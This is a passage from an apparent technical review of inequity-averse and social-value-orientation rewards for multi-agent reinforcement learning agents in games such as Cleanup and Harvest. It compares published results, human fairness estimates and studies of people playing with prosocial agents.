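Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, not the envy weight, and ρ controls how much the agent dislikes an uneven division. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and inequality doesn't matter. As ρ falls, the smaller return counts for more, until at minus infinity only the smaller return counts. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but in their formula that is ρ = 1.)

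Their Cleanup agents used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The table compares this reward with a weighted sum that has the same α.

| Own return | Other's return | Weighted sum (ρ = 1) | Combined reward (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.80 | 4.42 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 8 | 5.60 | 1.34 |

The weighted sum is highest when the agent gives up everything, which encourages the split into servers and collectors that McKee and colleagues saw among their altruists. The combined reward makes this split unattractive to both groups. For example, if one agent has 8 points and the other has none, the first agent's utility rises from 0.02 to 2.05 when the second gets one point.

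Unlike an inequity-aversion reward, this reward never increases when somebody earns less, as long as returns are positive. An agent that is ahead gains nothing by leaving apples uneaten unless its partner eats them, and an agent that is behind gains nothing by fining the leader. Wei and colleagues consider the lack of gain from fining a limitation, because their agents tended not to punish free-riders, and punishment helps sustain cooperation among people.

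The reward also depends on each agent's discounted future rewards, whereas a reward trace adds up past ones. If an agent cleans now and its partner eats apples fifty steps later, those apples count towards the value of the cleaning.

The formula can't take fractional powers of negative returns, so Wei and colleagues apply it to the sizes of the losses and subtract the result. This reverses the preference for equality. For example, two losses of 4 give a utility of −4, while a loss of 8 for the agent and none for its partner gives −0.02. The flaw probably did little harm, since the agents soon stopped fining each other and earned positive returns.

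Wei and colleagues varied α and ρ independently to separate the two motives. In Cleanup, more altruism (a lower α) led to more cleaning and a more even division of it, but when α became very small, both rewards and work became unequal. More concern for fairness (a lower ρ) made rewards and work more equal but hardly changed the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, altruism prevented the orchard's decline. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference, and even ρ = −10 only reduced the decline. These results suggest that a preference for fairness mostly affects how agents divide the benefits of cooperation, and that concern for other agents' rewards does more to produce those benefits.

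### Larger groups with a different algorithm

Mohamed and colleagues ran a more careful comparison. They trained their agents with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each agent had its own network and, in the main experiments, saw the whole map. Training lasted 5 million steps, or about 5,000 episodes. The researchers tried many settings on three random seeds, chose the best, and then trained new agents on eight other seeds. The results below come only from those eight, so lucky runs during tuning do not inflate them.

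The table covers the agents that could use each other's true rewards in their social preferences, and two types that used no information about others' rewards. The SVO agents added a weighted-sum term to their own reward. The benevolent agents added only a share of the others' mean reward trace. Clean Up had five agents and Commons Harvest had seven.

| Agents' reward | Clean Up: collective return | Clean Up: poorest agent | Clean Up: Nash welfare | Harvest: collective return | Harvest: poorest agent | Harvest: Nash welfare |
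|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 248 | 5 | 37 | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 | 178 | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 |
| SVO | 1,405 | 5 | 65 | 744 | 3 | 27 |
| Benevolence | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 657 | 1 | 6 |
| Own reward, rescaled | not given | not given | not given | 302 | 31 | 42 |

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents earned almost four times the return of self-interested agents. They earned about a third less than benevolent agents, but their poorest member received nearly 100 apples, while the poorest benevolent agent received none. The richest benevolent agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The SVO groups divided the work similarly, with the two poorest agents doing 86% of the cleaning.

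Inequity aversion also worked in a third game, *Escape Room*. On each step, five agents choose to stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and if at least three pull together, everyone at the door receives 10. The best possible total is 17, when three pull and two go to the door. Self-interested agents never learned to pull reliably, while inequity-averse agents reached 17 on all eight seeds.

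### What went wrong in Harvest?

The mean of −1,935 is misleading about the typical inequity-averse group in Commons Harvest. Its 95% confidence interval is ±4,576, wide enough to include the self-interested agents' 211. The mean and interval are almost exactly what would result if seven runs earned about zero and one lost about 15,500 points per episode. With eight runs, a single outlier among zeros makes the interval's half-width 2.365 times the mean, which is the ratio here. Losing 15,500 points would take about 300 hits with the fining beam per episode.

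This agrees with Mohamed and colleagues' description of agents that almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The typical group simply failed to eat, which is still worse than self-interest but is not the constant fighting that the average implies.

All seven agents in this experiment had the same preference, so any agent that was fined had a motive to retaliate. In Hughes and colleagues' 2018 experiment, a single envious agent policed four ordinary agents that had no such motive.

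Mohamed and colleagues' agents also had less information than those of Hughes and colleagues, who let every agent observe everyone's reward trace. Mohamed and colleagues used the traces to calculate rewards, but their list of what each agent observes doesn't include them, and each agent sees all the others in a single colour. An envious agent would therefore have had trouble telling which neighbour was ahead. If it can't aim its fines at the agents that harvest fastest, the others learn little about how to harvest from being fined.

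### A control that ignores the other agents

The last row of the table comes from a control in which the SVO angle is 0°. The agent receives its ordinary reward plus an extra share of its own reward trace. This makes its apples worth more without adding any reward based on other agents.

In Commons Harvest, rescaling alone raised the collective return from 211 to 302. This control also had the highest Nash welfare of all the types tested in that game, and its poorest agent was better off than the poorest agent of any other type. Changing the size and timing of a reward can evidently affect what an algorithm learns, even if the agent's interests stay much the same.

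Without this control, a reader might attribute a gain from rescaling to a social preference. The SVO and benevolent agents earned more than twice as much as the control, which supports a benefit for production beyond rescaling. The results don't support a benefit for welfare, because nearly all the extra apples went to a few agents. Under benevolence, one agent collected about 560 of the group's 657 apples.

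### SVO in other games

Guo and colleagues tested McKee and colleagues' target-angle reward in nine games, also with PPO. They chose the weight w by trying several values at 90°, then kept it fixed while changing the angle. All the agents in a group apparently had the same angle, so the experiment doesn't test whether mixed populations do better.

The table shows returns for seven of the games. The last column gives the best result when agents instead gave one another a fixed share of their rewards.

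| Game | Own reward | SVO 0° | SVO 45° | SVO 67.5° | SVO 90° | Best sharing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 0.02 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 | 1,780 |
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 80 | 68 | 238 | 255 | 420 |
| Coins | 39 | 12 | 160 | 162 | 162 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 210 | 416 | 630 | 648 | 741 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 6 | 292 | 321 | 401 | 415 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 104 | 105 | 107 | 228 | 505 |
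| Prisoner's Dilemma arena | 144 | 23 | 24 | 35 | 53 | 260 |

In Coins, players can take another player's coins at that player's expense. In the mining game, players can dig iron alone or more valuable gold together. In the mushroom game, some mushrooms reward the player who eats them and others reward the group. In Gift Refinement, tokens gain value when players give them away. In the arena game, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever they meet.

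The Clean Up results match the most robust part of McKee and colleagues' findings. Agents at 45° achieved little, and returns rose steeply somewhere between 45° and about 70°. Returns jumped similarly in open-field Harvest and in two other Harvest maps that Guo and colleagues tested. On all three Harvest maps, agents at 22.5° and 45° did slightly worse than agents at 0°, so a mild preference for sharing brought no benefit.

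The way the program computes the angle may explain why 45° had so little effect in Harvest. Guo and colleagues calculate the angle from the agents' rewards and don't mention traces. If the program compares rewards on each step, the observed angle is usually 0° when the agent eats an apple and 90° when another agent does. Both are 45° from a 45° target, so the penalty would be the same whoever gets the apple, and the agent would have no reason to leave apples for the others.

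The columns for 0° and for own reward confirm that a target-angle agent at 0° isn't simply selfish. Self-interested agents earned 232 in Mushrooms and 446 in Coop Mining, while agents at 0° earned 6 and 210. These games let players benefit each other, and a 0° agent loses reward when others earn. The rise from 0° to 90° therefore overstates how much SVO improves on ordinary self-interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, SVO agents at every angle earned less than self-interested ones.

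Sharing rewards directly did at least slightly better than SVO in all seven games, and much better in Harvest, Gift Refinement and the arena. In Harvest, altruistic agents left more apples on the map than agents that shared all their rewards. Guo and colleagues suggest that each altruistic agent may have held back so that others could eat, which wastes apples if every agent does it.

*Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) introduces a training method that adjusts each agent's learning updates to serve both the group's objective and the agent's own. It compares this method with SVO and other baselines, using five agents and three runs per method. In Harvest, SVO ranked second to the new method, ahead of self-interested agents and agents trained on the group's total reward. In Cleanup, a different baseline ranked second.

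SVO did poorly in the same paper's simplest game, in which two players each have a budget of 1 and decide how much to contribute to a common pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally, so the total payoff is 2 if neither contributes and 3 if both contribute everything. The total averaged 2.164 over 50 runs for SVO agents and 2.316 for self-interested agents, which means that they contributed about 16% and 32% of their budgets, respectively.

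A selfish player should contribute nothing, because it gets back only 0.75 for each unit it puts in. The 32% therefore suggests that the self-interested agents hadn't finished learning when training stopped, after at most 100 steps. The SVO agents may have moved towards contributing nothing faster, and a preference for equal shares wouldn't have stopped them.

### Why do the results differ?

The next table collects the results for inequity aversion. The 2018 returns come from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The games differ between teams, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

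| Experiment | Game | Agents | Self-interested | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cleanup | 5 | 89 | 275 |
| Wei and colleagues | Cleanup | 2 | 120 | 140 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Cleanup | 5 | 248 | 964 |
| 2018 | Harvest | 5 | 485 | 750 |
| Wei and colleagues | Harvest | 2 | 490 | 430 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Harvest | 7 | 211 | −1,935 |

The learning algorithm probably doesn't explain the pattern. Wei and colleagues used the algorithm closest to the original but found the smallest benefit in Cleanup, while Mohamed and colleagues found a large one with PPO. Short training doesn't explain the pattern either, since Wei and colleagues trained for about ten times as many episodes as Mohamed and colleagues.

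In Clean Up, inequity aversion still helps when agents can see only part of the map, although the task is harder. Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, retuned the settings and trained for 7 million steps. Inequity-averse groups collected 573 apples, compared with 964 when they could see the whole map.

Group size probably matters more. Mohamed and colleagues repeated Clean Up with three and seven agents and got the following collective returns and 95% intervals.

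| Agents in the group | Own reward | Inequity aversion | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 | 1,010 ± 19 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 | 1,530 ± 289 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 | 2,609 ± 298 |

With seven agents, the advantage of inequity aversion almost disappeared. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because an agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, though they didn't isolate this effect. That can't be the reason in Clean Up, because the settings they selected for three and seven agents had an envy weight of 0, so agents weren't penalized for falling behind.

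Dilution is a more plausible cause. The formula divides guilt by N − 1, so when an agent that is behind eats an apple, the leader's guilt falls only a third as much in a group of seven as in a group of three. This gives the leader less incentive to clean. The benevolent reward also averages over the other agents, but its tuned weight was 0.01 for three agents and 0.03 for seven, which exactly cancels the dilution. The guilt weight was 0.03 for both group sizes.

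Mohamed and colleagues may have been unable to use a stronger guilt penalty. At strong settings, their inequity-averse agents harvested nothing on any of the tuning seeds, so only weak penalties were usable. If their reward traces lasted as long as those in Wang and colleagues' experiments, then once the guilt weight β exceeded about 0.035, an agent ahead of all the others would receive a penalty for eating an apple larger than the apple's reward. The selected value of 0.03 is just below that limit, and the 0.05 used by Hughes and colleagues is above it.

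The best weight also depends on the game. In Escape Room, tuning selected a guilt weight of 1, more than thirty times the value for Clean Up with three or seven agents. An Escape Room episode lasts at most five steps, so an agent that is ahead of the others can be penalized only a few times, whereas in Clean Up the same lead can reduce its reward for a hundred steps or more.

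## How do these agents fare with unfamiliar partners, including people?

The agents in the experiments so far played with partners that had trained alongside them, so they may have learned their partners' habits more than how to cooperate. Tests with unfamiliar partners have had mixed results. Training with partners who had varied social preferences helped a selfish learner slightly in one two-player game but made it do worse in two others. People who played a coin-collecting game found prosocial agents much warmer than selfish ones and preferred them as partners.

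### Practising against partners with different preferences

Madhushani and colleagues first trained four agents together using the weighted-sum reward, with SVOs of −15° (competitive), 0°, 60° and 75°. They then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish learner against them, using only the game's own reward. Finally, they froze the learner and paired it with unfamiliar partners from the held-out test set in *Melting Pot 2.0*, a DeepMind collection of multi-agent games. The SVO agents served only as the learner's training partners.

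In the three two-player games, players walk around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens until one of them hits the other with a beam. The share of "cooperate" tokens a player holds then counts as its probability of cooperating, and each player receives its expected payoff. They can repeat this many times in an episode, which lasts at least 1,000 steps.

| Payoff to one player | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
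|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The SVOs made the practice partners behave differently. Four agents trained without intrinsic reward collected nearly the same mix of tokens, whereas SVO agents with higher angles collected more "cooperate" tokens. SVO also affected behavior in the five-player mushroom game, where Madhushani and colleagues added a fifth agent at 90°. Agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that reward others, while those with low or negative angles ate the selfish kind and even a spiteful kind that takes 0.1 points from the eater and destroys mushrooms other players could have eaten.

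The next table gives the learners' scores with the unfamiliar partners. In each test, the agent that earned the most gets 1 and the one that earned the least gets 0, and the score is the average over all the tests in a game. The score measures the learner's own reward, so exploiting a partner raises it. Some learners also practised against earlier, less skilled versions of their partners, a method called *fictitious co-play*.

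| Agent tested | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised against SVO partners | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| Same, with earlier versions | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Practised against selfish partners | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| Same, with earlier versions | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| Selfish agent without this practice | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |
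| Trained directly on the test partners | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

In Stag Hunt, the learner that practised against SVO partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The learner that practised against selfish partners had met only defectors, and it always defected. Madhushani and colleagues credit the first learner's conditional policy for its higher score, 0.876 against 0.856. The evidence is weak because the gap is small, the averages come from three training runs, and the table of scores has no error bars. The learner that also met earlier versions of the SVO partners seems to have had a conditional policy too, yet it scored lowest of all the trained agents in Stag Hunt.

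One reason may be that a learner that occasionally cooperates with defectors loses points each time. Madhushani and colleagues write that in Stag Hunt a player facing a defector gets the same reward whether it cooperates or defects, but by their own payoffs it gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

In Chicken, practice against SVO partners also produced a conditional learner, but it scored 0.696, compared with 0.745 for learners that practised against selfish partners. Most of the test partners were defectors or leaned towards defection. When a partner cooperated about 40% of the time, cooperating was the better reply, and the learners that had practised against selfish partners did so more often.

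In both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two learners that practised against SVO partners scored below a selfish agent that had no special practice. In the mushroom game, adding earlier versions of the partners raised scores far more than SVO did. Average scores over the four games were 0.73 after practice against SVO partners, 0.75 after practice against selfish partners, and 0.80 after practice against selfish partners and their earlier versions.

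### Why unconditional partners teach unconditional defection

A learner has a reason to become conditional only if the best reply depends on the partner. Suppose that a partner cooperates with a fixed probability p, whatever the learner does. The payoffs above then give these averages per interaction:

| Game | Learner cooperates | Learner defects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4p | 2 | Cooperate if p is above 0.5 |
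| Chicken | 2 + p | 5p | Cooperate if p is below 0.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3p | 1 + 4p | Always defect |

In Stag Hunt and Chicken, a learner that meets both cooperators and defectors earns more if it works out which kind it is facing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating against either kind of partner, so variety among the partners makes no difference. Madhushani and colleagues found that their SVO agents had learned only unconditional strategies in this game, and that all the learners trained against them defected against everyone.

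The weighted-sum reward makes this outcome almost inevitable. For an agent with angle θ, cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ, while exploiting one yields 5 cos θ, so cooperation is better when tan θ exceeds 2/3 (θ above about 34°). Against a defector, cooperation yields 5 sin θ and defection yields cos θ + sin θ, so cooperation is better when tan θ exceeds 1/4 (θ above about 14°). Agents at −15° and 0° therefore do best by always defecting, and agents at 60° and 75° by always cooperating. Between 14° and 34°, an agent would exploit cooperators and cooperate with defectors. Within a single interaction, at least, no angle from −15° to 90° makes an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

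An inequity-averse partner could do so, because enough guilt (β above 0.4 with these payoffs) turns the game into a Stag Hunt. A group of such partners might teach a selfish learner to cooperate conditionally. This is an inference from the formula, since Madhushani and colleagues used only SVO.

The test partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma were much less forgiving than the practice partners. Six of the ten tests use a partner that reacts to the learner's actions. One of these partners cooperates until the learner first defects, then defects for the rest of the episode. Over n interactions with it, constant defection earns 5 + (n − 1) points and constant cooperation earns 3n, so cooperation earns more from the third interaction onwards. A learner that has practised only against partners that don't react to it has had no chance to learn this.

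All the learners defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their scores should have been nearly equal, but they ranged from 0.702 to 0.783. Madhushani and colleagues leave the explanation for future work. The learners may have differed in how quickly they collected tokens and started interactions, which would affect their scores even if they all defected.

### Do inequity-averse agents behave like people?

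For many uses, people are the most important unfamiliar partners, and inequity aversion began as a model of human behavior. Hughes and colleagues checked whether their agents reproduce a human result from the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. Most people give between 10% and 50%, whereas a purely selfish person would give nothing.

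They built three small games in which two players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

| Game | Apples at the start | Effect of the button | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | The left player sends all its uneaten apples to the right room | Guilty agents |
| Give apples | Twice as many in the left room | The left player adds apples to the right room and loses none | Guilty agents |
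| Take apples | Twice as many in the left room | The right player removes the left player's uneaten apples | Envious agents |

Ordinary agents had nothing to gain from pressing the button in any of the games. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than ordinary agents in Dictate and Give, even though pressing it in Dictate could only reduce their own apples. Envious agents in Take removed the richer player's apples without gaining any themselves. The inequity-averse agents thus resemble people, who will also give up something for a stranger or reduce a stranger's advantage.

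The agents and people differ in how much they give. With two players, the Fehr–Schmidt formula makes giving worthwhile only if β is above 0.5, and the best gift is then exactly half. Many people give a fifth or a third, which is never optimal under the formula. Unlike human dictators, the agents can also eat some apples before they press the button, and a reward trace makes the guilt penalty depend on timing.

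The result in Dictate also suggests that the traces lasted fairly long. The giver loses 1 point by sending an apple across, but it avoids the later guilt from eating that apple, and its guilt falls again when the other player eats it. If these agents had the β of 0.05 used elsewhere, the discounted guilt for each apple would have to total more than 0.5 for sending it to be worthwhile, which requires a λ above about 0.92.

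### How the weights compare with human estimates

In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) pooled 289 estimates of people's two Fehr–Schmidt weights from 40 articles published since 1999. The mean weight on being behind was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and the mean weight on being ahead was 0.331. In an earlier version of the analysis, Nunnari reported slightly lower means, with an interval of 0.212 to 0.366 for the weight on being ahead. The estimates in that version also differed a lot between individuals and studies, and depended on the task and on who took part.

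| | Envy, α | Guilt, β | α divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues' best settings | 5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| People, Nunnari and Pozzi | 0.467 | 0.331 | 1.4 |
| People, earlier version | 0.426 | 0.290 | 1.5 |

The agents' nominal envy weight is more than ten times the human mean, and their nominal guilt weight is less than a sixth of it. However, the human figures come mostly from decisions with one set of payoffs, while reward traces penalize the agents repeatedly for the same lead. With a λ of about 0.985, this raises their effective guilt weight to 1.44, more than four times the human mean, and their effective envy weight to 144, about 300 times the human mean. Whether the agents' guilt is weaker or stronger than people's therefore depends on λ, but their envy is far stronger in both comparisons.

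The ratio between the envy and guilt weights doesn't depend on λ, and it clearly differs between people and these agents. People on average mind being behind only somewhat more than being ahead. Hughes and colleagues tuned their weights for results in the games, without trying to match people, and mostly gave guilt and envy to separate agents, whereas a person normally has both.

Agents with human weights would fine others much less often. In the earlier example of a group of five, an agent with Hughes and colleagues' weights gains by fining a leader who is more than about 4 points ahead. With Nunnari and Pozzi's mean human weights, the leader would have to be more than 27 points ahead. Much of the difference comes from guilt, since a fine of 50 would leave the punisher far ahead of the agent it fined.

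Yet in experiments that Fehr and Schmidt built their model partly to explain, people paid to punish free-riders, and cooperation then remained stable. Since individuals differ so much, a few people with strong envy could be doing the punishing, which the average would hide. Or people may punish for reasons other than differences in earnings.

### How people judged prosocial and selfish agents

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had people and agents play Coins together. In this game, two players of different colours pick up coins. Any coin gives the player who takes it 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The pair does best if each collects only their own colour.

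The agents had the weighted-sum SVO reward, with an angle of 0° (selfish) or 45° (prosocial), and trained by self-play, so they had never played with people. The selfish agents learned to take every coin, and their collective return stayed around zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they left most coins of the other colour alone and earned a much higher collective return. At 45°, a coin of the other colour is worth (1 − 2) × 0.71 = −0.71 to the agent, so an agent that maximises its own reward should leave it.

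McKee, Bai and Fiske also made a clumsy version of each agent, which replaced half its actions with random ones. They tested the resulting four agents in three online studies with 501 people in total. In the first two studies, each person played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each agent. People rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each partner seemed, and said which of two partners they preferred. They were also paid for their points. The second study raised every reward by 2 points so that nobody could lose any, in case losses were driving the reactions.

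In the third study, each person played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. A choice like this is better evidence than a stated preference, because people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear.

| Study | People | Warmth, 0° agents | Warmth, 45° agents | Competence, 0° agents | Competence, 45° agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
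| 1 | 101 | 0.75 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 99 | 0.79 | 2.48 | 2.35 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 301 | 0.79 | 2.14 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The ratings used a five-point scale, apparently numbered from 0 to 4. SVO changed perceived warmth by well over a point in each study and had a small effect in the opposite direction on perceived competence. In the first two studies, people preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably because it was worse at taking their coins.

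In the third study's regression, each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the same partner again by 2.10. Prosocial agents were rated 1.35 points warmer than selfish ones on average, which would multiply the odds by about 2.7. The paper doesn't report the share of people who chose each agent, but if 40% chose to play again with a selfish agent, about 64% would do so with a prosocial one. Perceived competence made no significant difference to this choice.

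People's scores predicted their choice of partner, but less well than their impressions did. In a regression that included both warmth and score, a one-standard-deviation increase in warmth multiplied the odds of playing again by 2.27, while the same increase in score multiplied them by 1.47. Warmth therefore seems to affect people's choices beyond the points they earn. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because an agent that spares a person's coins both raises that person's score and looks kind.

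The study shows that people like prosocial agents, but not that they cooperate with them. Participants' comments on this are mixed. One felt bad about a partner's niceness and tried not to take many points from it, while another admitted stealing a partner's coins "because it was easy" and then felt guilty. McKee, Bai and Fiske contrast this remorse with a 2021 argument that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI, but the second participant's remorse came too late to prevent the exploitation.

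The reward gives a prosocial agent no way to discourage this. Coins has no fining beam, so the only retaliation is to take the other player's coins. At 45°, doing so lowers the agent's reward however badly its partner has behaved, because the weighted sum doesn't depend on who is ahead. The agent would have reason to retaliate only if doing so changed the partner's later behaviour, and in self-play it met only copies of itself. Guilty agents, by contrast, stop holding back once they have fallen behind.

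### What people do in Clean Up

The other main experiment with people compared human groups with groups of agents, but the two never played together. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 120 people who played Clean Up in groups of five. The data come from the 2021 reputation study cited earlier as evidence that Clean Up is a dilemma for people. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, with half the groups starting in each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same and each person saw only their own bar.

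The agents in this study received an intrinsic reward that compares *contributions* where inequity aversion compares rewards:

r_intrinsic = −α max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β max(c_self − c̄, 0).

Here c_self is a decaying count of the agent's recent cleaning, and c̄ is the group's average. The weight α, between 2.4 and 3.0, penalises cleaning less than average, and β, between 0.16 and 0.20, penalises cleaning more. The formula has the same form as Fehr and Schmidt's, but α is now much like a guilt term, because an agent that cleans less than the others is usually the one that benefits from their work.

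Comparing contributions also gives agents an earlier signal. Reward-based guilt begins only after the waste is gone and someone has eaten, whereas this formula penalises agents as soon as another agent cleans more than they do. If five agents have cleaned equally and one then cleans for one more step, the formula implies discounted penalties of about 14 points for each of the other four, unless they clean too, and about 4 points for the agent that cleaned. As with inequity aversion, nobody is penalised while nobody cleans, so the first cleaning must still happen by accident.

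| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

People and agents played with different settings and episode lengths, so only comparisons between conditions within each group are meaningful. When they were identifiable, both groups cleaned more, earned more, and relied more on taking turns at the river and less on dividing it into territories. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for about 29% of the increase in people's returns and 47% of the increase in agents' returns.

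Identifiability raised returns for both agents and people, but by 78% for agents and only 25% for people. Anonymous human groups still earned 80% of what identifiable groups did, far from the collapse of self-interested agents in Cleanup, although the abstract describes these human groups as failing.

The anonymous condition removed both the players' colours and the information about what others had contributed, so either change could explain the result. People could also fine one another throughout, giving up 4 points to take away 40. Free-riders are easier to single out when each player has a distinct colour, so people may have cleaned partly to avoid fines. Participants said they were more concerned about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 against 1.8 on a seven-point scale), which fits concern for reputation but doesn't rule out concern about fines.

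Hughes, Zhu and colleagues believe that anonymity would not affect inequity-averse or SVO agents, because these agents' incentives depend on how rewards are distributed rather than who receives them. However, they didn't train such agents with and without anonymity. The argument is convincing for guilty agents, which can clean without knowing whom they are helping. It is less convincing for envious agents, which keep order in Harvest by fining whoever is ahead and so must be able to recognise that agent.

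### Restraint from fear of fines, or from a fairness term

An agent may leave an apple uneaten because it has learned that others will fine it for eating. This seems to be why the ordinary agents in Harvest held back when one envious agent policed them. An agent may also hold back because its own reward penalizes it for being ahead, as a guilty agent's does. The two kinds of agent can behave identically while the punisher is present.

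The apples games show that a fairness term can work without any threat. In Dictate and Give, the player in the right room cannot hurt the player in the left room, so the guilty agents that pressed the button could not have been trying to avoid retaliation. But those agents had only trained in games without punishment, so the results don't show whether an agent that learned restraint under threat would keep it once the threat was gone.

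The reward formulas suggest what to expect if the punisher leaves a trained Harvest group. These predictions are inferences:

| After the punisher leaves | Agent that learned to avoid fines | Agent with a guilt term |
|---|---|---|
| Learning has stopped | Keeps holding back, unless its policy depends on seeing the punisher | Keeps its policy |
| Learning continues | Eats more as it discovers that nobody fines it | Still has a reason to hold back while it is ahead of others |

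If the agents' networks are frozen, an ordinary agent that learned to spare apples to avoid punishment might keep sparing them long after anyone could punish it, because nothing updates its policy. It could therefore be mistaken for an agent rewarded for fairness. The difference would show once it started learning again.

Another problem is that people may punish for reasons other than unequal earnings. In a 2006 survey of the economics of fairness, Fehr and Schmidt discuss revenge as an alternative motive to reducing inequity. People might also punish someone for doing too little work. Suppose one player in Cleanup cleans often and still eats 60 apples, while another never cleans and eats only 5. An envious agent would fine the first player for being ahead, while a person who cares about contributions would fine the second for not cleaning.

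An agent that has learned to avoid punishment by envious agents has learned not to get ahead when they are nearby. With a person who punishes idleness, it could remain poor and idle and be fined repeatedly, and it could not adapt if its training had ended. Continued learning could correct this if the person always punished the same thing, because fines reduce the agent's extrinsic reward. A guilt penalty would not help the agent learn what the person wanted, because an idle agent with few apples would not incur it.

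Fining an agent that has a guilt term could even weaken its restraint. A fine of 50 pushes its trace far below everyone else's. With the trace settings in Wang and colleagues' work, the gap takes about 150 steps to shrink to a single apple. During that time the agent is behind, so its guilt term doesn't restrain it, and only the prospect of another fine would.

Hughes and colleagues do not report a test in which the punisher leaves a trained group, and neither of the studies with people varied the threat of punishment. A simple test would be to train one envious agent with four ordinary ones in Harvest, disable the fining beam, measure how many apples the group spares with its policies frozen, and then let the agents learn again. Researchers could repeat this with a group of five guilty agents. The envious agent would need to stay in the game, because removing a harvester would itself help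 the apples last.

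## Which parts were set by hand, and which have been learned?

Hughes et al. (2018) and McKee et al. (2020) let their agents learn how to act but set the rewards by hand, choosing the social preferences, their weights and which agents would have them. Other researchers have since left some of these choices to evolution, learning or chance.

### What the designers fixed

| Choice | Setting | Reason for the setting | Effect of changing it |
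|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the penalty | Gaps between agents' rewards (2018); distance from a target angle (2020) | Models of human behaviour from economics and psychology | A weighted sum favours high rewards for others, even if the division is uneven |
| Envy and guilt weights, α and β | 5 and 0.05 | Strongest results in a sweep | Strong guilt can stop agents from eating |
| Target angle, θ | 0°, 45° or 90° in uniform populations; random draws around five means in mixed ones | Evenly spaced values from selfish to altruistic | Mixed Cleanup populations earned 6.3 at a mean of 45° and 1,938.5 at 75° |
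| Weight on the SVO penalty, w | 0.2 in HarvestPatch, 0.1 in Cleanup | Highest collective return among uniform altruists | The best value differed between the two games |
| Trace decay, λ | The 2018 paper gives no value | None given | With β = 0.05, a leader's extra apple costs it 0.42 in guilt at λ = 0.9 and 1.44 at λ = 0.985 |
| Who has the preference | Some or all of five agents (2018); all 30 agents (2020) | Comparison of several mixes | One envious agent can police Harvest, but guilt works in Cleanup only if most agents have it |
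| Who counts as a peer | Every other player in the game, equally | None given | If agents care about their neighbours on a network, a well-connected agent often earns the least |
| Value of a point | The same for every agent | Part of both formulas | Neither team varied it |
| Fining beam | Costs the user 1 and the target 50 | Importance of punishment in human dilemmas | Envious agents have less reason to fine if firing costs more |

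Hughes and colleagues call the mix of agents "an additional hyperparameter", one more setting for the designer to tune. They warn that it needs particular care in games where the players' outcomes are asymmetric.

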